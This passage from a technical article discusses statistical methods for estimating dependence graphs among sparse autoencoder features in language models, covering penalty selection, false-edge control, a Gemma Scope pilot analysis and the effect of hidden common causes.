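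A better version treats a zero as a hidden Gaussian value below a cutoff. In the chain cut at zero, inverting the arcsine formula turns 0.590 and 0.442 back into 0.8 and 0.64, and the false edge disappears. The estimated graph then describes the hidden values, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that they are Gaussian. For an SAE, the natural hidden values are the encoder's raw outputs, which the analyst can record instead of estimating. But the covariance matrix of these outputs across a whole dictionary has no inverse, so this remedy is limited to small sets of features.

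### Score matching

Score matching fits a continuous density without computing its normalising constant, by comparing how fast the model's log density and the true one change. For non-negative data, a typical model is the truncated Gaussian

$$p(x)\propto\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12x^\top Kx+b^\top x\right),\qquad x_j\ge0$$

in which $K_{ij}=0$ means that there is no edge. The ordinary method requires the density to fade out at the edges of its range, and non-negative data often pile up there. Hyvärinen's correction gives each coordinate less weight near zero. If $p_0$ is the true density, it minimises

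$$\int p_0(x)\sum_j x_j^2\left(\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial\log p_0(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^{2}dx$$

*Generalized Score Matching for Non-Negative Data* (2018) replaces $x_j^2$ with functions that grow more slowly, which can greatly improve accuracy.

This solves a different problem from the one SAE codes pose, because a truncated Gaussian can be close to zero but is exactly zero with probability zero. *Estimation of High-Dimensional Graphical Models Using Regularized Score Matching* (2015) explicitly assumes densities that are twice differentiable for positive values, which excludes a point mass at zero. If an analyst applies Hyvärinen's version anyway, every term for feature $j$ contains a factor $x_j$ and vanishes on tokens where the feature is off. The fit for that feature therefore uses only its active tokens and contains no information about what makes it fire.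 The method of Liaw and colleagues is more flexible but has the same limitation, because it infers edges from second derivatives of the log density.

| Method | What an edge means | Main difficulty with SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision matrix | one feature improves the linear prediction of another | non-linear effects add and remove edges |
| Ising model | firing depends on firing, given the other supports | ignoring strength can add edges |
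| Hurdle model | firing or strength depends on firing or strength | strengths are not Gaussian, and few tokens have both features active |
| Nonparanormal | hidden Gaussian values are conditionally dependent | ties at zero |
| Score matching | continuous strengths are conditionally dependent | exact zeros violate the model |

The hurdle model matches the structure of the codes most closely, but the Ising model is simpler and uses every token to estimate firing. Fitting both the linear graph and the Ising graph is a sensible minimum. Where the two graphs differ, the cause is often a strength effect or a non-linearity, which the analyst can look for in the raw codes.

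### How much text rare features need

All these methods need to see features fire together, or see enough text to notice that they don't. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens co-fire on one token in a million. Suppose they actually exclude each other, as two features covering different parts of one concept might. The evidence for this is a co-firing count of zero, and under independence a sample of $n$ tokens gives that count with probability

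$$(1-10^{-6})^n\approx e^{-n/10^6}$$

This falls below 0.05 when $n$ reaches about 3 million. But a dictionary of 131,072 features has 8.6 billion pairs, so at the 0.05 level about 430 million independent pairs would pass the test by chance. To keep the chance of any false exclusion below 5 percent, the probability for each pair must be at most $0.05/(8.6\times10^9)$, which takes about 26 million tokens.

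| Firing rate of both features | Chance co-firings per million tokens | Tokens to detect exclusion, one pair | Tokens after correcting for 8.6 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30,000 | 260,000 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 120,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 million | 26 million |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 300 million | 2.6 billion |

The number of tokens required grows with the inverse square of the firing rate. For features without neighbours, this is about $e^{4w}$, where $w$ is the width, so rarity makes the requirement exponential in width, though far smaller than the $e^{12w}$ in Wu and colleagues' bound. The figures assume that the two features never fire together and that tokens are independent. If two features that each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens fire together half as often as chance predicts, detecting the dependence in a single pair with 80 percent probability takes about 20 million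 tokens instead of 3 million.

Attraction is much easier to detect than exclusion. If the two features co-fire at ten times the chance rate, 3 million tokens will contain about 30 co-firings, compared with three expected under independence. The corrected test detects a dependence this strong about 95 percent of the time. In a graph built from a few million tokens, most edges between rare features will therefore be positive, whatever the true balance of attraction and exclusion.

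Even strong dependence between rare features produces a correlation near zero. If two features each fire on 0.1 percent of tokens, their correlation is $-0.001$ when they never fire together and 0.009 when they fire together ten times as often as they would if independent. A linear graph with a cutoff of 0.01 would show neither relationship, although the second corresponds to an Ising coupling of 2.3.

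Conditioning can reduce the amount of text needed to detect dependence. Suppose B fires on 1 percent of tokens, and A and C each fire on a tenth of those tokens and nowhere else. If A and C are independent given B, they co-fire 100 times per million tokens, which would appear as a strong link in a co-activation graph. If they instead exclude each other given B, about 30,000 tokens are enough to show it, because B fires on 300 of them and independence would predict three co-firings. Without conditioning on B, detecting the same exclusion takes 3 million tokens, because independence would predict only one co-firing per million.

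When two features never co-fire, a regression without a penalty drives their estimated coupling towards minus infinity, because ever more negative values fit the data slightly better. Lynn avoided this by considering only inputs that fired together with the target neuron at least once, which leaves out every exclusive pair. A penalty keeps the coupling finite, but it can also make complete exclusion look the same as independence. For two features that each fire 0.1 percent of the time, with no other features in the model, any penalty above 0.000004 in the $\pm1$ coding sets the coupling to exactly zero. An analyst can separate the two cases by reporting the number of co-firings expected by chance beside each missing edge. If that number is 0.1, the data provide almost no evidence about the pair, but if it is 50, a count near zero is clear evidence of exclusion.

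## Setting the penalty and separating stable edges from chance

The penalty largely determines how many edges the graph has. As an analyst raises it, the graph estimated from the same table of codes goes from joining almost every pair of features to having no edges, so the finding that features are sparsely connected depends partly on the choice of penalty. The common rules for choosing the penalty differ in whether they optimise prediction, fit per edge, repeatability across samples, or the number of false edges.

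### Prediction and selection need different penalties

The lasso penalty is usually chosen by cross-validation. This splits the tokens into, say, ten parts, holds out each part in turn, fits the regression on the other nine, and measures the prediction error on the held-out part. It then picks the penalty with the lowest average error, which approximates the penalty that predicts best. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that the best-predicting penalty is the wrong one for finding edges. In its example, feature $a$ correlates with one other feature and everything else is independent. As the numbers of features and samples grow, the probability that this penalty selects the wrong neighbours for $a$ approaches 1.

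A short calculation shows why. Suppose the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by $c$ standard errors and drops those smaller than that. Shrinking the one true coefficient, which is large, adds $c^2$ to the prediction error, measured in squared standard errors. An irrelevant feature adds something only if its coefficient exceeds $c$ by chance. With $m$ irrelevant features the total is

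$$1+c^2+2m\big[(1+c^2)\,Q(c)-c\,\varphi(c)\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $Q(c)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $c$. For 256 features the minimum is at $c=2.24$, and about six irrelevant features enter alongside the one true neighbour. For 16,384 features it is at $c=3.36$, and about 13 enter. The sample size has dropped out of the formula, so more text does not reduce these numbers.

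The same thing happens in real data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so the shuffled genes were useless for predicting the outcome. The cross-validated lasso still kept 14 of the shuffled genes.

A popular alternative is to choose the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. In simulations with 100 predictors, Freijeiro-González and colleagues found that this rule included fewer irrelevant predictors than choosing the penalty with the minimum error, but missed some relevant ones. When neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.9 and the relevant ones were spread out among them, both rules led to some irrelevant predictors being selected in place of relevant ones nearby.

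The graphical lasso has a similar conflict. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) points out that the penalty must be large enough to recover the right zeros, but the known bound on the graphical lasso's largest error grows linearly with the penalty.

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* offers a formula aimed at false edges instead. For a target feature with standard deviation $\hat\sigma_a$ and a total of $p$ features, it sets

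$$\lambda(\alpha)=\frac{2\hat\sigma_a}{\sqrt n}\;Q^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2p^2}\right)$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold for a coefficient is at least 4.9 standard errors with 256 features and at least 6.4 with 16,384. Under the assumptions of the paper's recovery theorem, the estimated graph then has at most a 5 percent chance of joining two components that are separate in the true graph. This guarantee does not limit false edges inside a component, where all the false edges in the earlier diamond and star examples lie. If most features belong to one large component, it covers few of the possible false edges. A stronger guarantee is hard to get because the chance of a particular false edge depends on the true covariance matrix, which is unknown.

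### Charging for each edge

The extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) puts a price on edges. In the version that Foygel and Drton adapted to Gaussian graphs in 2010, the analyst fits graphs at many penalties and picks the edge set $E$ that minimises

$$-2\,\ell(\hat\Theta_E)+|E|\log n+4\gamma\,|E|\log p$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $|E|$ is the number of edges and $\gamma$ is a constant from 0 to 1. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the ordinary BIC.

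An edge with a small partial correlation $\rho$ improves the first term by about $n\rho^2$. With a million tokens and 16,384 features, the BIC penalty is 13.8 per edge, so edges with partial correlations above 0.0037 are kept. Even if all the features were independent, about 27,000 of the 134 million pairs would pass. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ adds a term that corrects for the size of the search. This raises the penalty to 33.2 and the cutoff to 0.0058, which only about one pair would pass by chance. Freijeiro-González and colleagues found that the ordinary BIC was the best of their three rules when samples outnumbered predictors but overfitted badly otherwise.

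### Repeatability across subsamples

Another approach is to estimate the graph on many random subsamples of the data and see which edges recur. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010) use this to choose the penalty in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*. If two nodes are joined in a fraction $\theta$ of the subsamples, the instability of that pair is $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which peaks at 0.5 when the edge appears in half of them. StARS averages the instability over all pairs and takes the smallest penalty that keeps the average under a limit, usually 0.05.

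Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the selected graph contains all the true edges with high probability, but they do not prove that it excludes false ones. The usual limit on average instability, 0.05, is extremely loose for large dictionaries. It allows a tenth of all pairs to be connected in only half of the subsamples, which is about 3,300 pairs with 256 features and 860 million with 131,072. Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz (2016), in *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models*, also require small subgraphs to be stable, and report better recovery whatever the shape of the graph.

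Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced, uses the recurrence of each edge directly. The analyst runs the estimator on, say, 100 random halves of the data and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of them. If $q$ is the average number of edges per run and $P$ is the number of pairs, the expected number of false edges $V$ satisfies

$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{P}$$

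Under the theorem's assumptions, a false edge appears in one half of the data with probability at most $q/P$, and therefore in both of two disjoint halves with probability at most $(q/P)^2$. An edge that appears in a share $\pi$ of all halves must appear in both halves of at least a share $2\pi-1$ of such pairs. By Markov's inequality, a false edge reaches that share with probability at most $(q/P)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and summing over at most $P$ false edges gives the bound.

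256 features form 32,640 pairs. At $\pi=0.9$, an analyst who lets each run return about 160 edges can expect at most one false edge in the final graph. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results barely change for $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9. *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models* (2021) objects that users still have to choose two of the three quantities (edges per run, threshold and error bound) arbitrarily.

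The bound rests on two assumptions. The first, that the estimator does no worse than random guessing, is mild. The second is that the false edges are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that each is as likely as any other to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the second is stronger than one would wish, although the bound held up well in their numerical tests. Exchangeability is doubtful for SAE features because they differ greatly in how often they fire.

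They also tried the method on a graph over 160 of the genes, with the bound set at 30 false edges among 12,720 pairs. The selected graph changed very little over most of the range of penalties. When they shuffled every gene separately, so that the true graph was empty, stability selection returned few edges or none, while the plain graphical lasso returned many more. This is a good test of protection against chance, but the shuffled genes were all independent, so there were no indirect links that an estimator could wrongly select as direct ones.

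### Error rates for individual edges

A lasso coefficient comes without a usable standard error because the penalty has biased it. The *debiased lasso* estimates the bias and adds it back:

$$\hat b_j^{\text{deb}}=\hat b_j+\frac{z_j^\top(y-X\hat b)}{z_j^\top x_j}$$

Here $y$ is the target feature, $x_j$ is the column for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the residual from a nodewise lasso of $x_j$ on the other predictors. If the penalty has shrunk $\hat b_j$ too far, the prediction error still correlates with $z_j$, and the fraction converts that correlation into a correction for $\hat b_j$.

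In the diamond, where the lasso joined $Y$ to $X_3$ at every useful penalty, the false coefficient was $0.714\lambda$. Debiasing with the same penalty in both regressions reduces it to $2.86\lambda^2/(0.28+1.2\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.005$, the coefficient falls from 0.0036 to 0.00025. With a million independent tokens the standard error is 0.001, so the false edge falls from 3.6 standard errors to 0.25, and an ordinary test no longer detects it.

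This method needs sparse regressions but not incoherence. *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity* (2026) uses the nodewise lasso to find the neighbours of one predictor, then uses a low-dimensional model of those neighbours alone. The lasso must select the right neighbours for this to work, which requires conditions much like incoherence. With a few hundred features and a million tokens, neither method is necessary, because standard tests exist for unpenalised partial correlations.

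Testing all 134 million pairs while keeping the chance of even one false edge below 5 percent requires a cutoff of about 6.3 standard errors. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported edges that are false, allows a lower cutoff. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure picks the lowest cutoff at which the number of edges expected by chance is at most a chosen share of the edges found. If 10,000 edges pass and the analyst accepts 10 percent false ones, the cutoff is about 4.5 standard errors. Weidong Liu proposed a method of this kind for Gaussian graphs in 2013, using the residuals of nodewise regressions.

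These cutoffs depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rare features. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1 percent of a million tokens should co-fire once on average, with a standard deviation of one. Six co-firings is five standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution gives a probability of $3\times10^{-7}$ for a count at least that high, but the Poisson distribution, which is nearly exact here, gives $6\times10^{-4}$, about 2,000 times as much. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, around 80,000 independent pairs would reach that count. The EBIC cutoff has the same problem. Exact tests on the counts fix this for co-activation, but they are much harder when conditioning on thousands of other features.

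*Knockoffs*, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, avoid $p$-values altogether. For each predictor the analyst builds a fake copy that has the same relations to the other predictors but no direct connection to the target. The lasso receives both, and the number of fakes that beat their originals estimates the number of false selections. If $W_j$ is the size of the original's coefficient minus the fake's, the method keeps features with $W_j\ge t$, for the smallest $t$ that satisfies

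$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

where $q$ is now the permitted false discovery rate.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, controlling the false discovery rate at 10 percent requires at least ten selections. If the method is run separately for each target, it returns nothing for a feature with fewer than ten detectable neighbours, so in a sparse graph the analyst has to pool the count over many targets. Near-duplicate features are also a problem. If B and B′ correlate at 0.98, the standard construction makes each knockoff correlate with its original at 0.96 or more, and the lasso can hardly distinguish the original from the knockoff. The method still controls the false discovery rate, but it finds few true edges.

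### The graphs over Gemma Scope features

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) controls error more empirically. Its estimator first uses the features' supports to find candidate neighbours, then selects among them with a nodewise lasso, and finally chooses which edges to keep by comparing them with resampled null data. The study applies this estimator to Gemma Scope SAEs on two corpora: FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge.

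The resulting graphs are sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Some of this structure appears in both corpora and some in only one. The graphs only weakly match decoder similarity and raw correlation. This is consistent with edges that reflect conditional dependence, but it is not strong evidence for them, because a lasso that selected arbitrarily among near-duplicate features would also produce graphs that differ from the raw correlations.

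A preliminary online analysis gives the edge counts needed to judge this kind of calibration. It looks like a precursor to the 2026 study because it uses the same SAE suite, FineWeb and almost the same pipeline, but neither its text nor the study's abstract mentions the other. Unlike the study, it screens by correlation. Its numbers therefore illustrate the method and are not the study's results.

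The pilot used layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs on only three layers of that model, all with 131,072 features. The pilot's SAE had about 134 active features per token, so the average feature fired on 0.1 percent of tokens. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Record the codes on random FineWeb sequences and compute the correlation of each pair of features.
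2. Convert the correlations to $z$-scores, apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and keep a limited number of top candidates for each feature.
3. Try a range of penalties for each feature, run the lasso on its candidates, and keep an edge only if both regressions select it.
4. Repeat all this on 30 resamples, each with a matching null run in which every feature's column is shuffled separately.
5. Keep edges that recur more often than the shuffled runs can account for.

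In the pilot, 204,609 edges appeared in at least one of the 30 real runs, but shuffling produced 196,273, so 96 percent of them could be due to chance. The pilot kept the 57,047 edges that appeared in at least two runs. Shuffling produced 1,981 edges at that threshold, for an estimated false share of 3.5 percent. Only 302 edges, among 227 features, appeared in all 30 runs.

Small groups in this last set were easy to interpret. One covered possessive pronouns, another forms of "to be", and another words such as "which" and "who" followed by verbs. The largest component had 98 features, and its communities were less coherent. Many of the smallest components appeared to be duplicate features with similar decoder directions and were not interpreted.

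### Reading the null counts

The published counts are cumulative. Subtracting each row from the one before separates edges that barely recur from those that recur often.

| Runs containing the edge | Real data | Shuffled data | Shuffled as share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 147,562 | 194,292 | 132% |
| exactly 2 | 25,618 | 1,871 | 7.3% |
| 3 or 4 | 16,264 | 109 | 0.7% |
| 5 to 9 | 9,879 | 1 | 0.01% |
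| 10 to 19 | 3,897 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 29 | 1,087 | 0 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Edges seen in exactly two of the 30 runs make up 45 percent of the retained set, and their estimated false share is 7.3 percent, about double the headline figure. These edges can still be real, because a small sample will often miss a weak dependence between rare features. But counting them as stable is a much looser standard than Meinshausen and Bühlmann's, whose usual thresholds correspond to between 18 and 27 of 30 runs. Only 1,389 edges appeared in 20 or more runs.

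In the first row, shuffled data produced more one-off edges than real data did, so the null does not reproduce the number of chance edges in the real runs. One likely reason is that real neighbours take up some of the limited candidate places and explain variation that chance neighbours would otherwise fit. If so, the null overstates the number of chance edges, and the 3.5 percent may be too high an estimate of pure chance.

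The zero counts are also uncertain, because there was only one shuffled run for each real one. When the observed count is zero, the expected count could still plausibly be as high as three. Chance would then account for less than about 1 percent of the 302 edges seen in every run.

The chance edges are also far from exchangeable. Each shuffled run produced about 6,600 edges. If these fell evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would appear in more than one of the 30 runs, but 1,981 did. That much repetition would be expected if all the edges fell among roughly 4,400 of the 131,072 features. The stability-selection bound is therefore unreliable here. At a threshold of 18 runs, it gives about 0.1 expected false edges if chance edges are equally likely on all pairs, and around 100 if they are limited to pairs among 4,400 features. The shuffled counts are more informative because shuffling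 preserves each feature's firing rate.

Rare co-firings probably explain much of the chance total. The pilot lists 200 activation samples per feature. If that means a typical feature fires about 200 times, each run has around 200,000 tokens, and two independent features co-fire 0.2 times on average. Two co-firings then give a $z$-score of about 4, and the normal distribution underestimates the probability of this by a factor of roughly 500. Comparing with shuffled data avoids the error that a test based on the normal distribution would make.

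The pilot's counts also show that StARS would be a weak test of stability here. Even if a coin flip decided whether each of the 204,609 edges appeared, the average instability over all pairs would be 0.000012, about 4,000 times below the usual limit. StARS would therefore select a lighter penalty than the pilot's, even though 96 percent of the edges seen at least once in the pilot could already be due to chance.

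### What shuffling leaves untested

Shuffling each column separately keeps each feature's activations but removes every relation between features. The null hypothesis is therefore that all features are independent of one another, so rejecting it does not establish that any particular pair is conditionally dependent.

In the chain A–B–C, A and C correlate at 0.36 only because of B. After shuffling, their correlation is close to zero. If the lasso joins A and C in the real data because screening left B out of the candidates, the edge will recur across runs but almost never appear in the shuffled data. The estimated false discovery rate for this indirect edge will then be near zero. The 3.5 percent therefore estimates how many edges independent features would produce, as a share of those retained, and puts no limit on the share that are indirect or confounded.

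The interpretable groups don't settle this, because co-activation graphs also group related features. Features for "has been" and for the words that follow it would fire together whether or not their link was direct.

The pilot's caveats cover part of the problem. The result is not a true precision graph because the codes are not Gaussian, and it depends on the correlations used for screening, so it is best read as a sparser version of the correlation structure. "Stable" refers only to resampling from the same dataset, which does not show whether the features are faithful to the model. According to the same caveats, the 302-edge set is extremely restrictive and the pipeline's settings need more thorough testing.

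### Stable but wrong

Resampling one corpus measures how much the estimate varies but doesn't detect bias, which is the same in every resample. In the diamond at $\lambda=0.05$, the false coefficient joining $Y$ to $X_3$ is 0.036, and its standard error is about $1/\sqrt n$. The regression of $Y$ therefore selects the false edge in about 87 percent of samples of 1,000 tokens and in nearly every sample of 10,000. A stability threshold of 0.9 would reject the edge in the smaller samples and accept it in the larger ones, so collecting more text at the same penalty makes the false edge look more reliable.

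Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *randomised lasso* addresses this particular bias by varying the penalty as well as the data. In each run, every predictor gets its own penalty $\lambda/W_k$, where $W_k$ is drawn at random between some $\alpha$ and 1. Suppose each penalty is either $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$ with equal probability. In the diamond, $X_3$ stays out when

$$0.6\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\le\lambda_3$$

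which requires $\lambda_3=2\lambda$ and at least one of the other two to equal $\lambda$. That happens in three runs out of eight. With ample data and a small $\lambda$, the true neighbours enter every time while $X_3$ enters in only 62.5 percent of runs, so a threshold of 0.9 now removes the false edge. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can recover the right variables even when incoherence fails, provided that no small group of predictors is too close to linearly dependent. Near-duplicate features break that condition.

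Randomised penalties still condition on the same columns, though, so they can't account for a common cause missing from those columns. Resampling tokens also leaves the dictionary fixed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, emphasise that separately trained SAEs often learn different features. So an edge can appear in all 30 resamples and have no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same layer.

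### Null data that keep the indirect links

Testing for a direct link between A and C requires null data that has no such link but keeps all their indirect ones. The *conditional randomisation test*, proposed by Candès and colleagues in 2018, builds such data one pair at a time. The analyst models the distribution of A given every other feature except C, draws many artificial columns for A from that model, and recomputes the strength of the A–C edge with each. The $p$-value is the share of all columns, including the real one, that give an edge at least as strong as the real column does.

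For the Gaussian chain, the artificial A is $0.6B$ plus noise with variance 0.64. It has a correlation of 0.36 with C, as the real A does, so an indirect edge is not unusual under this null. Shuffling A instead would make the same edge seem highly significant. For on/off features, the model could be a logistic regression for the probability that A fires on each token.

The computation is manageable if the analyst tests only the edges that an earlier step retained, using text that was not used to select them. With 57,047 candidates and a false discovery rate of 10 percent, detecting 1,000 direct edges requires $p$-values of about 0.002, or about 600 artificial columns per edge. Modelling A is harder. If the model misses part of A's dependence on B, the artificial columns lose some of the indirect link, so an indirect edge looks direct. Shuffling A only among tokens with the same values of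 the other features would avoid the model, but with thousands of features almost every token has a unique combination of values, so few tokens could be shuffled.

*Model-based resampling* tests the whole pipeline instead. The analyst fits a joint model, such as an Ising model, with the A–C edge removed, simulates new codes from it, and repeats the screening, penalty choice and lasso on the simulated table. If A–C keeps reappearing, the pipeline can create that edge from the rest of the graph. In the diamond it would reappear almost every time, exposing as false an edge that looked stable under the earlier resampling. Removing the edge before refitting is essential, because a model that contains the false edge would simulate codes in which it is real.

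| Null data | What stays intact | What a surviving edge rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature shuffled separately | each feature's own activations | chance among independent features |
| Only the target feature shuffled | relations among the other features | chance when the predictors are correlated |
| Conditional randomisation | the target's relations to all features but one | indirect links through recorded features, if the model of the target is right |
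| Simulation without the edge | all the other fitted relations | errors that the pipeline creates by itself, if the joint model is right |

An edge can also be compared with alternatives from the real data. Shen and colleagues propose a set of parent features for a child feature, then compare it with each of its subsets and with other sets of the same size, using the same tokens where the child is active. These alternatives keep the ordinary correlations of the data, so they provide a stricter test than shuffled columns. Shen and colleagues also use different data for selecting the structure, validating the thresholds and reporting the results, a precaution that would improve any of the methods above.

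## Hidden common causes, omitted features and noisy measurement

Resampling and null data cannot reveal a cause that is missing from the dataset. When B was omitted from the chain A–B–C, A and C had a partial correlation of 0.36. Every feature graph omits many variables that could have the same effect.

### What the table omits

Some omitted variables are properties of the text. A document's topic makes whole groups of features more likely to fire. A token's position also matters, and its identity can activate several features at once, since features for a word, its part of speech and its usual context all respond to it. Other omitted variables are inside the model, including concepts for which the SAE learned no feature and, in models that send each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks, the choice of expert. The analyst omits more variables by keeping only the most active features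 or by screening pairs before the regression.

The SAE's *reconstruction error*, $e = x - \hat x$, collects everything in the activation vector that the decoder failed to rebuild. It can link features because the encoder reads the whole vector. If $w_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its bias, the raw value is

$$z_i = w_i^\top x + b_i = w_i^\top \hat x + w_i^\top e + b_i$$

An error that varies along a direction shared by two encoder rows therefore moves both features. Features in later layers also depend on it.

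Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this error has a great deal of structure. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and tested them on the rest. The regressions used the activation vector to predict 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's size. They also predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs miss whole subspaces of the activations. When new SAEs were trained on the predictable and unpredictable parts of one error, the predictable part gave slightly more interpretable features. Some of the error thus seems to consist of ordinary features that the dictionary lacks.

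A wider SAE learns some of the omitted features, but Engels and colleagues found that the tokens larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs reconstruct poorly. Estimating a second graph from a wider SAE is therefore a weak check for omitted causes.

The error is easy to compute, so an analyst can add its size or its leading principal components to the table as extra columns. Adding the full error vector would condition on too much. With that vector and all features except $i$ and $j$ held fixed, the activation vector can vary only along $d_i$ and $d_j$. When both features are active, the encoder's two equations then usually determine both strengths, and the edge disappears for the same reason that the graph of raw values was empty.

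### A sparse matrix minus a low-rank one

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, start from the precision matrix of all variables, recorded and hidden. Call its blocks $K_O$ for the recorded features, $K_H$ for the hidden variables, and $K_{OH}$ for the links between them, with $K_{HO}$ as its transpose. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the joint log density is, up to a constant,

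$$-\tfrac12\big(x^\top K_O\,x + 2x^\top K_{OH}\,h + h^\top K_H\,h\big)$$

To find the distribution of $x$ alone, complete the square in $h$ and integrate over it. The square contributes only a constant, and the terms left over give the precision matrix of the recorded features:

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = \underbrace{K_O}_{S} - \underbrace{K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}}_{L}$$

The matrix $S$ encodes the graph the analyst wants, in which an edge means that two features are dependent given the other features and the hidden variables. The matrix $L$ captures the effect of omitting the hidden variables, and its rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most the number of those variables. $L$ usually has few zeros, so $S-L$ is dense even when $S$ is sparse. The identity is matrix algebra and holds for any invertible covariance matrix, so it also applies to linear graphs over SAE codes.

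Take one hidden cause $H$ with variance 1 and $m$ children $X_i = H + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The children have no direct links, so $K_O = I$. The hidden cause has $K_H = m+1$, and each entry of $K_{OH}$ is $-1$. Hence

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = I - \frac{1}{m+1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top, \qquad \rho_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = \frac{1/(m+1)}{m/(m+1)} = \frac1m$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Any two children have a correlation of 0.5, however many there are, but their partial correlation falls as $m$ grows, because the other children together reveal more about $H$.

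| Children | Correlation of each pair | Partial correlation | False edges | Independent tokens needed for five standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 225 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 45 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4,950 | 250,000 |

A cutoff of 0.05 on partial correlations would therefore draw no edges among the 100 children of one cause, but all 45 edges among the ten children of the other. With exact correlations, standardised features and the halved squared error, the nodewise lasso gives every sibling the coefficient $(1-2\lambda)/m$, so its graph switches abruptly from complete to empty as the penalty $\lambda$ rises past 0.5.

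With 100 children and only 1,000 tokens, the lasso keeps a haphazard subset of siblings, because the coefficients are below 0.01 while the sampling noise is about 0.03. With a million tokens and a weak penalty, all 4,950 false edges between siblings would look stable, as the false edge in the diamond did.

### Estimating the graph and the hidden part together

Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate both matrices at once by adding a second penalty to the graphical lasso:

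$$(\hat S,\hat L) = \arg\min_{S,L}\ \operatorname{tr}\big((S-L)\hat\Sigma\big) - \log\det(S-L) + \lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1 + \operatorname{tr}(L)\big)$$

The constraints are that $S-L$ is positive definite and that $L$ has no negative eigenvalues. The second constraint makes the trace of $L$ equal to the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so penalising the trace sets many of them to exactly zero, much as the penalty on absolute entries produces zeros in $S$. The problem is convex, and the analyst doesn't need to know the number of hidden variables.

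One test used the monthly returns of 84 large American companies over 216 months. The ordinary graphical lasso produced a graph with 646 edges. The new estimator found five hidden variables and kept 135 edges, including those linking AT&T with Verizon and Merrill Lynch with Morgan Stanley. Its model had fewer parameters in total, 639 against 730, and its fitted distribution was closer to the sample covariance. This is decent evidence that market-wide movements accounted for most of the 646 edges, although no one knows the true graph for stock returns.

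The split is unique only if each feature has few neighbours in $S$ and the effect of the hidden variables is spread over many features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the first condition by $\mu$, which is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of $S$. They measure the second by $\xi$, which ranges from about $\sqrt{h/p}$, when $h$ hidden variables act on nearly all $p$ features, up to 1, when $L$ is concentrated on a single feature. The two parts are locally distinguishable if the product $\mu\xi$ is below one half, though their recovery theorem requires a smaller product that depends on the covariance matrix. With five widespread hidden variables and 256 features, $\xi$ is roughly 0.14, so the one-half bound allows about three non-zero entries per row, including the diagonal. With 16,384 features, it allows about 28.

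The single hidden cause shows what happens when the conditions fail. Its covariance matrix fits two descriptions equally well. One has no edges and a hidden variable, with $S = I$ and $L = \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/(m+1)$. The other has no hidden variable and an edge between every pair of children. Since the likelihood is the same, only the penalties can choose between them:

$$\underbrace{\gamma m + \frac{m}{m+1}}_{\text{hidden cause}} \;<\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\frac{m(2m-1)}{m+1}}_{\text{edges}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > 2 + \frac1\gamma$$

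With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a small $\lambda$, the estimator detects a hidden cause if it has more than 12 children, but reports a fully connected group of features if the cause has fewer. If 20 features really are joined to one another with these strengths, the estimator wrongly removes all 190 edges and reports a hidden variable. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, because both imply the same distribution.

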